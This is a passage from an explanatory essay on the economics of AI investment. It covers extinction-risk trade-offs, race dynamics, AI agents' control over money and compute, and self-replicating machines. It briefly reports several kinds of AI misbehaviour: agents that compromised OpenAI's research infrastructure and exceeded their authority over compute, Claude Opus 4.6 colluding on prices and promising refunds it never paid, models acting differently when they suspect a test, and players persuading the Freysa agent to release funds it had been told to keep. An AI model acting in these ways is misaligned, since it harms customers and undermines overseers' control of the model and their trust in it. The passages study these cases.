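Owners can also pay to check what their agents do, for example with hidden tests. Pinter finds that more checking doesn't always raise welfare if capacity stays the same. When every firm checks more, useful production grows, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit.

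Moving money from capacity to verification avoids this problem. In Pinter's example, firms install 1.196 units of capacity and agents divert 0.443 of them, leaving 0.753 units of useful capacity. Enough checking to reduce the weight on the score by 1 per cent costs about as much as 0.0054 units of capacity. If firms pay for it by installing that much less, diversion falls by the same amount and useful capacity stays at 0.753 units. The fall in diversion then lowers the chance of disaster, so agents do more useful work.

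This result also holds in the two-sector model for any sector whose agents divert, even one where adding capacity would raise welfare. A policy based on it is therefore better than a general cut, which might fall on the wrong sector. The result assumes that checking works at a known cost and that owners have already chosen capacity and checking to maximise profit.

### Parameters from language models

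To gauge the size of these effects, Pinter asked four language models to assess an imaginary British economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gave three assessments. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity and that the chance of a common disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Multiplying that chance by the share of income a disaster would destroy gives an expected loss of at most about 0.24 per cent of output.

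The disaster risk itself adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. All twelve central assessments also rule out a second, high-diversion outcome. But two of the 36 scenarios that the language models supplied, both pessimistic, imply chances of disaster of about 68 and 83 per cent.

These figures are poor evidence that the risk is low, because the inputs are opinions from language models. Pinter asked the models directly how much agents would divert without any disaster risk, so the low diversion in the results mostly reflects their answers. In some answers, diversion meant cheating on tests, and in others it meant damage to shared systems. The twelve assessments are also far from independent, because they came from four models trained on much of the same text. Pinter kept capacity fixed and did not ask about the cost of installing it, so the exercise does not estimate how much companies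 overinvest.

### What companies can't charge for

Research on ordinary innovation suggests that companies invest too little. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, estimates that research and development by American companies has a private return of about 21 per cent and a social return of about 55 per cent, even after subtracting the business that companies take from one another.

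Customers receive much of the gain that companies don't keep. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, and little to railway engineers or owners. They expect AI developers to keep more of the gain than the average firm does, but still only part of it.

These estimates apply better to AI research than to data centres. Rivals can learn from a published algorithm, but they can't copy a data centre, and its owner can charge for every hour the chips are used. Overall, the evidence favours spending more on research that others can use and on checking AI agents, rather than on simply adding capacity. Even for research, average past returns are a poor guide to the risk of accidents, and an algorithm that rivals copy can make their systems more dangerous as well as more useful.

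### Growth against the risk of extinction

Slower investment also delays whatever good AI would do. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs that delay against the risk that AI kills everyone. In the simplest model, using AI for another year raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, the average American should accept an annual risk of up to about 1.7 per cent.

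As people get richer, v rises and they should become more cautious. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. At 2 or more, satisfaction has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. The results below are for an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent:

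| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should stop immediately in all three cases. Jones says both risk figures are made up, so the table mainly shows how much the answer depends on them.

Saving lives raises the extinction risk worth accepting from AI far more than making people rich does. In a second model, society takes this risk once, when it adopts AI. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 per cent, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29 per cent. By the same reasoning, if AI would cut yearly deaths from 1 per cent of people to 0.5 per cent, a year's delay would lose about as many present lives as a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction would on average. Leaving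 aside lost income and future generations, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the extinction risk by more than 0.5 percentage points.

This treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would justify more caution. Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI that new goods give richer people more to spend money on, which can make them more willing to risk their safety for consumption.

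Jones's rule is about what society should choose, but an owner can apply it to herself. Suppose AI would raise her consumption by 30 per cent a year and she already consumes ten times the average. At γ = 1, her v is 8.3 and she would accept an annual risk of 3.6 per cent, about twice what the average person would accept. At γ = 2, her v is 69 and she would accept only 0.4 per cent. A rich AI founder who weighs the danger honestly can therefore still take more or less risk than is right for everyone else.

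In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones argues that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk would often be justified, even without counting future generations. Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. To the extent that safety research takes chips and staff away from building better models, this is an argument for changing what companies reinvest in.

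### Why restraint by one company may not help

If a company cancels a small order for chips, its rivals can buy the chips instead. Rivals with fixed budgets buy all of the cancelled chips when factories are sold out, but only about half if a 1 per cent fall in price reduces production by 1 per cent.

Rivals also gain customers, which can make restraint costly even when it reduces total investment. Suppose two companies share a profit of 40. If both hold back or both expand, each gets 20. If only one expands, it gets 32 and the other 8. Each expansion also adds a 3 per cent chance of a disaster that costs both companies 200, or 6 each on average. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's:

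| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 20, 20 | 2, 26 |
| A expands | 26, 2 | 8, 8 |

Whatever B does, A gains 6 by expanding, and the same is true for B. So both expand and each gets 8, although each would get 20 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma exists only while the companies think the risk is small. If each expansion carried more than a 6 per cent chance of disaster, either company would do better to hold back, whatever its rival did. But the public also suffers in a disaster, so it would want the companies to stop at a much lower risk than 6 per cent. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the comparison and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

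A race can continue even when winning it is a bad bet. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on a model of two countries racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people. The leader pays a cost I and gets most of the prize V, while the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π the system causes a ruin that costs both of them D. Their payoffs are

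leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Suppose I is 10, D is 100, S is 0.2 and π is 0.8. Leading has a higher expected payoff than following once the prize is worth more than about 21, but that payoff is positive only above 47. Between those values, each country races because it expects the other to race, even though both expect a net loss.

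The original model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the players are identical and that the danger is the same whoever leads. A country that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's has an even stronger reason to race.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other, so reinvesting a larger share is not always more dangerous.

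### Could autocracies outgrow democracies?

Saving matters more for national growth once machines can build more machines. With the figures from the earlier growth example, a country that reinvests 60 per cent of output grows by 10 per cent a year and one that reinvests 70 per cent grows by 15 per cent. If the second country starts at half the size of the first, it catches up in about 16 years. A government that doesn't face elections might find it easier to hold down consumption for that long. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Trammell discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI.

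Past evidence does not show that autocracies have a general advantage. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) infers governments' priorities from results in more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019, and finds that democracies on average did more for the long term. According to UChicago Harris' *Personalist Penalty*, the economies of autocracies under a single dominant leader have grown more slowly than those of democracies and of autocracies with stronger institutions.

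Average growth rates may be misleading, however, because growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and a single autocracy that reinvested heavily for decades could outgrow all the others. The evidence also comes from economies that needed workers, where adding more machines soon brought smaller gains.

A country can also grow by attracting other people's savings. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, or after a year at 100 per cent. Democracies might do well in this competition if investors trust their courts more, but these countries would have to keep taxes low, which makes it harder to share the gains from AI.

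### When agreements change the result

An agreement to hold back works if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. In the payoff table, a company gains 6 by cheating on a rival that holds back. If inspectors catch cheats 60 per cent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 10. The agreement also has to cover everyone who could buy the chips its members give up.

Companies and countries that compete repeatedly can punish cheating themselves. A cheater gains 6 in the first round but loses 12 in every later round if its rival responds by expanding too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the competition between the United States and China as a series of such interactions. The threat of retaliation fails if one round of cheating produces a permanent lead, because the rival then has no later chance to respond. Inspectors therefore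 have to discover a secret expansion before it changes who is ahead.

If each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, neither gains by cheating, and reliable inspection may reassure both enough that penalties aren't needed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing makes cooperation on safety research harder, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems worse. Talks that make falling behind less frightening could then reduce that risk even if they don't limit anyone's chips.

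Delay makes enforcement harder. Other countries can sanction a tax haven today with little loss to themselves because its economy is small. Trammell and Patel warn that in an automated world the country that attracts the most capital could soon outgrow the rest combined and ignore their sanctions. They hope AI will help with monitoring and let governments make promises they can't break, but they call that hope tenuous.

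## What AI agents decide about money and computing power

Managers can hand part of a spending decision to an AI agent. How much the agent then controls depends on what people can still refuse or undo. Suppose a company has $10,000 to spend this month:

| Delegated authority | What the agent does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends buying $10,000 of computing time | Whether to place the order |
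| Spends within a budget | Orders the computing time without asking | The $10,000 limit and what it may buy |
| Sets budgets | Gives computing $7,000 and advertising $3,000 | Whether to reverse the plan |
| Controls assets | Uses the money as it chooses | Nothing, because nobody can overrule it |

Most of the AI agents that companies described in 2025 and 2026 either give advice or spend within a budget. Agents that set budgets appear mainly in experiments. The closest thing to an agent that nobody can overrule is software that holds cryptocurrency.

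People can decide less than the formal limits on an AI agent imply. A manager who approves 500 of an agent's recommendations a day without reading them still has the right to refuse them, but the agent has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

### Agents that make purchases

OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that can act before the user asks. Depending on which accounts the user connects, they can browse the web, send emails and buy things (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

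AI agents' authority over money depends on the settings. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes Wallet, a feature that completes purchases in ChatGPT once the user approves them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request after the user agrees. In both cases, the agent advises and then carries out the user's decision.

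Visa and OpenAI plan to let agents buy things without asking the user each time. Users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can use and choose when it needs approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). If a user set a cap of $200 a month and required approval for purchases above $50, the agent could make four $50 purchases a month on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that banks worry about customers who overspend, agents that buy the wrong item, and customers who deny having authorised a purchase.

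Visa and OpenAI intended to explore letting Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, buy compute or paid access to other software within set limits, according to Shopifreaks' *Visa partners with OpenAI to let AI agents make payments for users* (2026). An agent with that permission would decide whether to reinvest whenever more compute would help it finish a job. Each purchase might be tiny, but if a company ran thousands of such agents, together they could decide how much of its computing budget is spent.

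### What "led" means in Anthropic's 26 per cent

AI labs have delegated far more research than purchasing. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind these figures.

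The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides an AI lab's work into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's part in each from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). "Leads" is a 4, which means the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

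The 26 per cent therefore measures work, and an AI system can lead a lot of work while deciding little about money. Suppose a lab has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI leads 26 of them, such as fixing code and watching training runs for faults. If people decide whether to start a $500 million training run, they still control most of the spending.

People also approved the compute. Anthropic's managers and directors agreed to the purchase contracts described in "Who controls AI spending inside companies". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write.

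Agents nevertheless partly determine how much compute a project uses. They can start other agents to help them, so the researcher who sets a task doesn't decide all the computing that goes into it. In August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and those in the top tenth by usage each used more than $7,000 a day.

Anthropic ran a project in which agents had more freedom. People chose a problem in AI safety (how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one) and wrote the scoring rules. Claude agents then designed every experiment and decided which ones to use compute on. In 800 hours of combined work, they used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour, and closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents'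 method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

AI agents may soon be good enough to advise on larger choices. Anthropic looked at 129 research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the person 51 per cent of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64 per cent. This comparison favours the models, because Anthropic picked only moments when the person had chosen badly and used another copy of Claude to judge the suggestions.

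Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they oversee agents and allocate compute. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August. The company screens every action before an agent takes it. In August it blocked more than 21,000 actions, about one in 47,000. In a sample week in July, safety work received 6 per cent of all research compute but 12 per cent of the compute used for research that AI carried out. The higher figure could reflect the agents' own choices, although people may have given them more safety tasks.

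Agents have sometimes exceeded their authority over computing resources. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

Restricting a model doesn't necessarily reduce a lab's use of compute. In August OpenAI limited where researchers could run its Astra model, and within a week Astra's use of chips in the training work that OpenAI analysed had fallen by 59.2 per cent. Other models used about 85 per cent of the compute this freed. Researchers found other uses for the chips, so in this case the strong tendency to keep computing came from people.

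### Can an AI system own anything?

No major legal system recognises an AI system as the owner of property. Money in an account that an agent controls belongs to the person or company behind the agent. In the United States, Idaho passed a law against granting AI legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two ways the law could develop. A government could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for it. Or it could make the agent itself a legal person, able to sue and be sued. Such an agent would need its own assets to be held liable, because a court that ruled against it would otherwise have nothing to seize.

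A company is an artificial legal person that can own property, so an AI system might get close to ownership by running one. An AI cannot be a director of a Delaware corporation, because the state requires every director to be a natural person. Limited liability companies (LLCs) have looser rules. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that somebody could form an LLC, write an operating agreement that requires it to follow an algorithm's decisions, and then leave the company. The algorithm would then control the company's assets, with no human member left to interfere.

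In Delaware, an LLC that loses its last member normally has to wind up unless another joins within 90 days. Bayern suggests that two LLCs could get around such rules by owning each other. Other lawyers doubt that judges would accept this, and the arrangement seems to be untested in court. The LLCs would also have trouble opening bank accounts, because American banks generally must first identify a human who controls the company.

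Since 2021, Wyoming has let some LLCs hand their management to software on a blockchain. By law, somebody must be able to update the software, and the company still has members who own it. An AI agent in charge of such a company could set budgets, but the members could change the rules.

Cryptocurrency comes closer to letting an AI system control money in practice, because whoever holds a wallet's secret key can move the funds, regardless of the holder's legal status. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI system that posts on social media. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet, so Truth Terminal could ask him to spend the money but could not spend it itself.

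In Freysa, a game that began in November 2024, developers put an AI agent in charge of a prize fund. They instructed it never to release the money and designed the system so that they could not overrule it. Players paid to send the agent messages, and after 481 failed attempts, one persuaded it to pay out about $47,000. Even when no person can reverse an agent's decisions, the agent can end up under the control of whoever is best at persuading it.

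An operator can also lock the key inside a secure chip, where even she can't read it. The agent could then spend money that nobody else can access. But it would still run on a computer that somebody pays to rent, and that person could switch it off.

Who formally owns a company may matter less than whether the owner monitors it. If the owner lets an agent run it and never looks at the accounts, the agent can reinvest the company's earnings for years without owning anything.

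### Simulated and real shops

Researchers have tested how AI agents use money by putting them in charge of small businesses. Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Its score is the value of its cash and unsold goods.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while one human player made $844. But Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Some agents misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. One decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

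Vending-Bench 2 (November 2025) lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to cheat, and scores models by their final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478 at launch. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, about an eighth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy would earn. Both models are now several releases old.

An agent that turns $500 into $8,018 must have put a lot of its early income back into stock. This tells us little about how inclined the agent is to reinvest, because it was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance after a year. An obedient agent with no interest in growth would buy the same stock. The business also has only one machine, so once the shelves are full, the agent can't invest further income productively and would accumulate cash whether it was eager to invest or cautious.

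Opus 4.6 also agreed prices with competing agents and promised refunds that it did not pay. It had not been told to do either, but it had been told to put its balance above everything else. Such behaviour may come from taking an instruction literally, in which case it would disappear under a different instruction.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, Claudius didn't take the offer. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and it sold a large batch of metal cubes for less than it had paid.

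Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Newer Claude models had better records of costs and customers, the business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius also had an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which set targets and reviewed requests for generous treatment of customers. Seymour Cash had authority over Claudius's budget but imposed little discipline, approving about eight such requests for every one it refused. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000.

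Claudius reinvested little in its first month because it had little profit to reinvest. Training that rewards a model for being helpful explains its discounts at least as well as a preference for present customers over future growth does, so the accounts alone don't establish that preference. Poor bookkeeping explains much of the remaining shortfall in profit.

### Agents that have to earn their keep

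Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave agents a stronger reason to look after their resources. They ran 24 simulated worlds of six agents, using GPT and DeepSeek models, for up to 25 days each. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day plus 0.08 per call to its language model. An agent whose energy reached zero was eliminated. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solved them. Agents could send messages, vote, run for office and give energy to one another, but Zhang and Shang gave them no economic strategy.

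In the twelve main worlds, which had puzzles, the agents made 86 transfers worth about 135 units in total. Some were loans, and two of the worlds had no transfers. Thirty-four transfers went to agents that could not otherwise have paid the next day's charge, and 30 of these recipients survived it. In an extra world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but made no transfers.

The main comparison tested the effect of authority over budgets. In half of these worlds, the agents elected an allocator who decided which of them got each puzzle. In the other half, the winner held only a title, and the system assigned puzzles at random. Inequality was 0.085 higher with a real allocator, on an index that averages the Gini coefficients for work and energy. The difference was 0.122 among GPT agents and 0.047 among DeepSeek agents. Allocators gave themselves more of the work, but puzzles went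 unassigned on fewer days. The p-value was 0.025, exactly the limit Zhang and Shang had registered in advance. With only twelve worlds, a different outcome in one of them could have changed whether the result met that limit.

Twelve more worlds each had one feature changed, with four worlds for each change. Removing the instruction to survive barely changed how often agents rescued one another. When running out of energy had no effect, agents made only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in matched worlds, but they still held 89 contested elections over who would hand out the puzzles. The agents therefore responded more to the consequences of running out of energy than to the word "survive", which is evidence against simple obedience to the prompt. They could still be imitating their training text, where stories of people sharing food during a famine and competing for office are common.

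The study can't measure reinvestment, because agents had nothing to invest in. They could earn energy, spend it or give it away, but they could not use it to become better at solving puzzles. They also managed their energy poorly. In the twelve main worlds, they earned 944 units from puzzles and spent about 1,470 on model calls. The average agent lasted about 11 days, while one that did nothing could have covered the daily energy charge for 12. An agent that uses more energy than it earns might be investing in future income, or it might be sending more messages than it needs to.

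### How patient are language models?

Patience affects how much people save, so experimenters have asked language models the questions economists use to measure it, such as "Would you rather have $100 today or $125 in a year?" Someone who finds the two equally attractive has a discount rate of 25 per cent a year.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide money between a payment now and one a month later at a range of exchange rates. They gave it similar tasks about risk, generosity and food. Its choices fitted a single set of preferences more closely than human subjects' choices did, but this consistency weakened when the researchers worded the tasks differently.

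Goli and Singh (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored earlier payments much more than people usually do. GPT-3.5 chose the earlier payment however much larger the later one was. GPT-4 sometimes chose the later one, but its discount rates were still well above human ones.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's choices closely fit hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience is strongest over short delays:

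value today = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 0.25 and the delay is in months. An agent would take 100 now over 115 next month, because the 115 is worth only 92 to it. Offered 100 in twelve months or 115 in thirteen, it would choose the 115, because today those are worth 25 and about 27 to it. When the twelfth month came, it would change its mind and take the 100. If a company let such an agent set budgets, the agent would plan to reinvest next year, then pay the money out instead when the time came.

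That prediction assumes that a model would act as its answers suggest, which is doubtful. A person who waits for $125 has to do without $100 in the meantime, but waiting doesn't deprive a language model of anything, because it has no use for the money and experimenters rarely pay it. The model may just be writing what a person would answer.

One of Goli and Singh's results supports this reading. The GPT models were more patient in German and Mandarin, which mark the future tense weakly, than in languages that mark it strongly. Economists have reported the same pattern among human speakers. This difference would be expected if the models imitate each language's writers, but not if they have a fixed discount rate of their own.

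Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which models choose as if maximising a consistent set of preferences, and other work that disputes whether those preferences are stable. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient to settle the question, even for the models of 2025. They also cite tests in which almost all models did barely better than guessing on profit-maximisation problems. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so this weakness has probably shrunk faster than the doubts about stability.

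### An experiment that would separate the causes

An agent that puts most of its income into compute may have a stable tendency to reinvest. It may also be following instructions, copying what companies in its training text do, or miscalculating. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by giving the same agent the same budget many times and changing one condition at a time.

Suppose the agent runs a simulated company with 100 units of computing capacity. As in the earlier growth example, each unit earns 0.5 a year and a fifth of the units wear out annually. Every year the agent divides the income between new capacity, cash and payouts to the owner. New capacity costs 1 a unit and starts earning the next year. The simulation ends after ten years, and everything is then worthless.

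An agent that wants to maximise total payouts should reinvest everything until year 7 and nothing after that. A unit it buys in year 7 earns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.32 in the remaining years, or 1.22 in total, which is more than it cost. A unit it buys in year 8 earns only 0.9. This plan pays the owner about 766, compared with 223 if the agent never reinvests and nothing if it always reinvests everything.

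To measure propensity, the experimenter gives the company an unexpected 10 in some runs and compares them with runs that are otherwise identical:

reinvestment propensity = extra spending on AI / extra money received

If the agent buys 7 more of capacity, its propensity is 0.7. The correct figure for maximising payouts is 1 up to year 7 and 0 from year 8. The experimenter then varies three things:

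- **Instructions:** The agent should maximise payouts, keep the company at its current size, or manage it with no stated goal. Keeping the size constant takes 20 a year, so none of the unexpected money should go into capacity.
- **Horizon:** The simulation lasts five years, ten years, or has no announced end. With five years, the agent should stop buying after year 2.
- **Ownership:** Payouts go to a named person, a charity, or an account that pays for the agent's own running.

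This makes 27 combinations. Some runs should also replace the computing capacity with ice-cream machines that earn the same returns, because an agent could be keen on growth in general without favouring AI. Others should use a different language or neutral symbols, as Zhang and Shang did with political terms. The pattern of results would then point to a cause:

| Cause | What the experimenter would see |
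|---|---|
| Stable propensity | The agent keeps buying capacity with money that its instructions tell it to pay out, in every wording and for every owner |
| Obedience | Buying follows the stated goal, and small hints change it a lot when there is no goal |
| Imitation | Buying changes with the wording or language although the returns stay the same |
| Incompetence | The agent buys too much in some runs and too little in others, and a calculator reduces both errors |

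More than one cause can operate at once. An agent might obey a clear goal perfectly but favour compute when it has no clear goal. The second case may matter most to companies, since managers rarely write instructions that cover every use of money. Hadfield and Koh compare these gaps to those in an ordinary contract, and give the example of an agent told only to go and make $1 million. Even a slight preference for compute could have a large effect across many agents, particularly if companies whose agents favour expansion outgrow the rest. "Whether competition favours machines that build more machines" examines that possibility.

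The ownership condition would be the hardest to interpret. If an agent buys more capacity when the income pays for its own operation, it might be trying to keep itself running, or it might be imitating robots in fiction. Training can also hide a tendency to reinvest, because developers' rules discourage models from acquiring more resources than a task needs, as "Whether an agent's propensity to reinvest is a matter of alignment" explains.

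A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real money. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Experimenters could check for this by giving some agents small real budgets for computing time and comparing their purchases with those in the simulation. They would have to repeat both trials for each new model, since the results for one may not hold for the next.

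## Whether competition favours machines that build more machines

If companies whose AI agents prefer to buy compute outgrow the others, that preference could spread without anyone choosing it. Their owners would have little reason to complain, because in the earlier growth example whoever reinvests more eventually has more left over for other uses too. It is harder to say whether competition can also favour machines that multiply when nobody gains from it.

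### People and machines as rivals for resources

Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops this distinction. In his framework, people and machines both absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and both supply work:

X_h + X_m = Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

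Here X_h and X_m are what people and machines absorb, Y is total output, L is the work each group supplies and A is its productivity. T is a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land.

Suppose a machine absorbs 2 units of output a year. If it adds only 1 unit, each extra machine leaves less for people. If it adds 3, each extra machine leaves 1 more unit for people, and the economy can support a larger human population. Korinek calls machines in the second case symbiotic. His "absorption frontier" shows every combination of human and machine populations that the economy could sustain.

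Machines can gain a larger share of resources under ordinary property law if they start with more, produce more or are more patient. In Becker's model, the most patient household ends up with all the capital. Machines can also take resources outside the market, as computer viruses do. They don't need to be conscious to do any of this. Korinek finds that an economy could run with machines alone, each producing what the others need.

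If land or energy is scarce, machines that multiply can take what people need to live. Korinek's proposed remedies are a guaranteed subsistence income, property rights reserved for people, and policies that steer technology. He lists signs that machines may already be gaining, such as rising programmer pay and Silicon Valley land prices, and a falling labour share of income. These signs are weak evidence, because an ordinary software boom could also produce them.

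### Software that makes machines first

Korinek's framework allows machines to absorb more and more, but doesn't explain why their owners would let them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) offers an explanation in which every firm maximises profit and people control the electricity.

In the model, machines make consumption goods and new machines. Each machine's software has a parameter h, the number of new machines it builds before the rest of its output goes to consumption goods for people. The software therefore has a reinvestment propensity of one for the first h units of output and zero after that. A machine lasts for one generation and installs its own software on every machine it makes, so a machine with h = 1 exactly replaces itself. Occasionally, a copying error changes h slightly.

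Suppose H machines and E units of electricity produce

F(H, E) = 4HE / (H + E)

and the supply of electricity is fixed at E = 1. Ely and Szentes assume that the first machines in an economy are almost infinitely productive. This formula relaxes that condition, since the first machines here add at most 4 each, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
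|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The efficient economy has one unit of machines, reinvests half its output and leaves the other half, 1 unit of output, for people. Whether it stays that way depends on what buyers know about the software.

### Buyers who can see h

If buyers can see h, they can pay a different price for each version. In the efficient economy, a machine costs 1 and so does a unit of electricity. A firm that runs a machine with h = 1 pays 2 in total and sells one new machine and one unit of goods for a total of 2, so it breaks even.

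A machine with h = 1.1 makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 units of goods. If buyers pay nothing for this version, the firm earns 0.9 from the goods and spends 1 on electricity, so it does better to leave the machine switched off, and the version dies out.

The low price is essential because if buyers paid 1 for either version, the firm would earn 2 from the self-promoting machine, break even, and have no reason to switch the machine off. Ely and Szentes prove that prices can keep the efficient economy stable when software is visible, but some sets of market prices would still let the variant spread.

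### Buyers who can't

If buyers can't see h, the amount of output a machine puts into building new machines, every machine has the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. Machines with h = 1 replace themselves, while a variant with h = 1.1 grows by 10 per cent a generation. If the variant starts as one machine in a thousand, it becomes as common as the original in about 73 generations. There is then one unit of each type, and the two share the electricity. Together they produce 2.67 units of output, of which 2.1 go into new machines and 0.57 go to people.

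Versions with a still higher h can spread in the same way until no version can make more copies than the machines already in use. That happens at H = 3, where each machine has a third of a unit of electricity and produces exactly one new machine. Output is 3, the reinvested share is 100 per cent and consumption is zero. People can't restore consumption by giving one machine more electricity, because h has reached 4 by then, the most a machine could produce with unlimited electricity.

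Versions that make more copies become more common, even if no machine has goals. The arguments in "Whether an agent's propensity to reinvest is a matter of alignment", by contrast, depend on machines having goals.

### Buyers with an imperfect measurement

Ely and Szentes think the most realistic case is an intermediate one, in which a firm sees a noisy measurement of how many machines a machine's maker produced before buying that machine. If the error is never larger than a, the measurement for an efficient maker always falls between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers pay the same for any machine with a measurement in that range.

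Suppose they are as harsh as possible with the rest and destroy every machine whose maker's reading is too high. A variant's growth factor is then

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the chance that the error is no larger than x. In the table, the error is at most 0.1 in either direction, and its likelihood falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to nothing at 0.1.

| h | Chance of detection | Growth factor per generation |
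|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | just under 1 |
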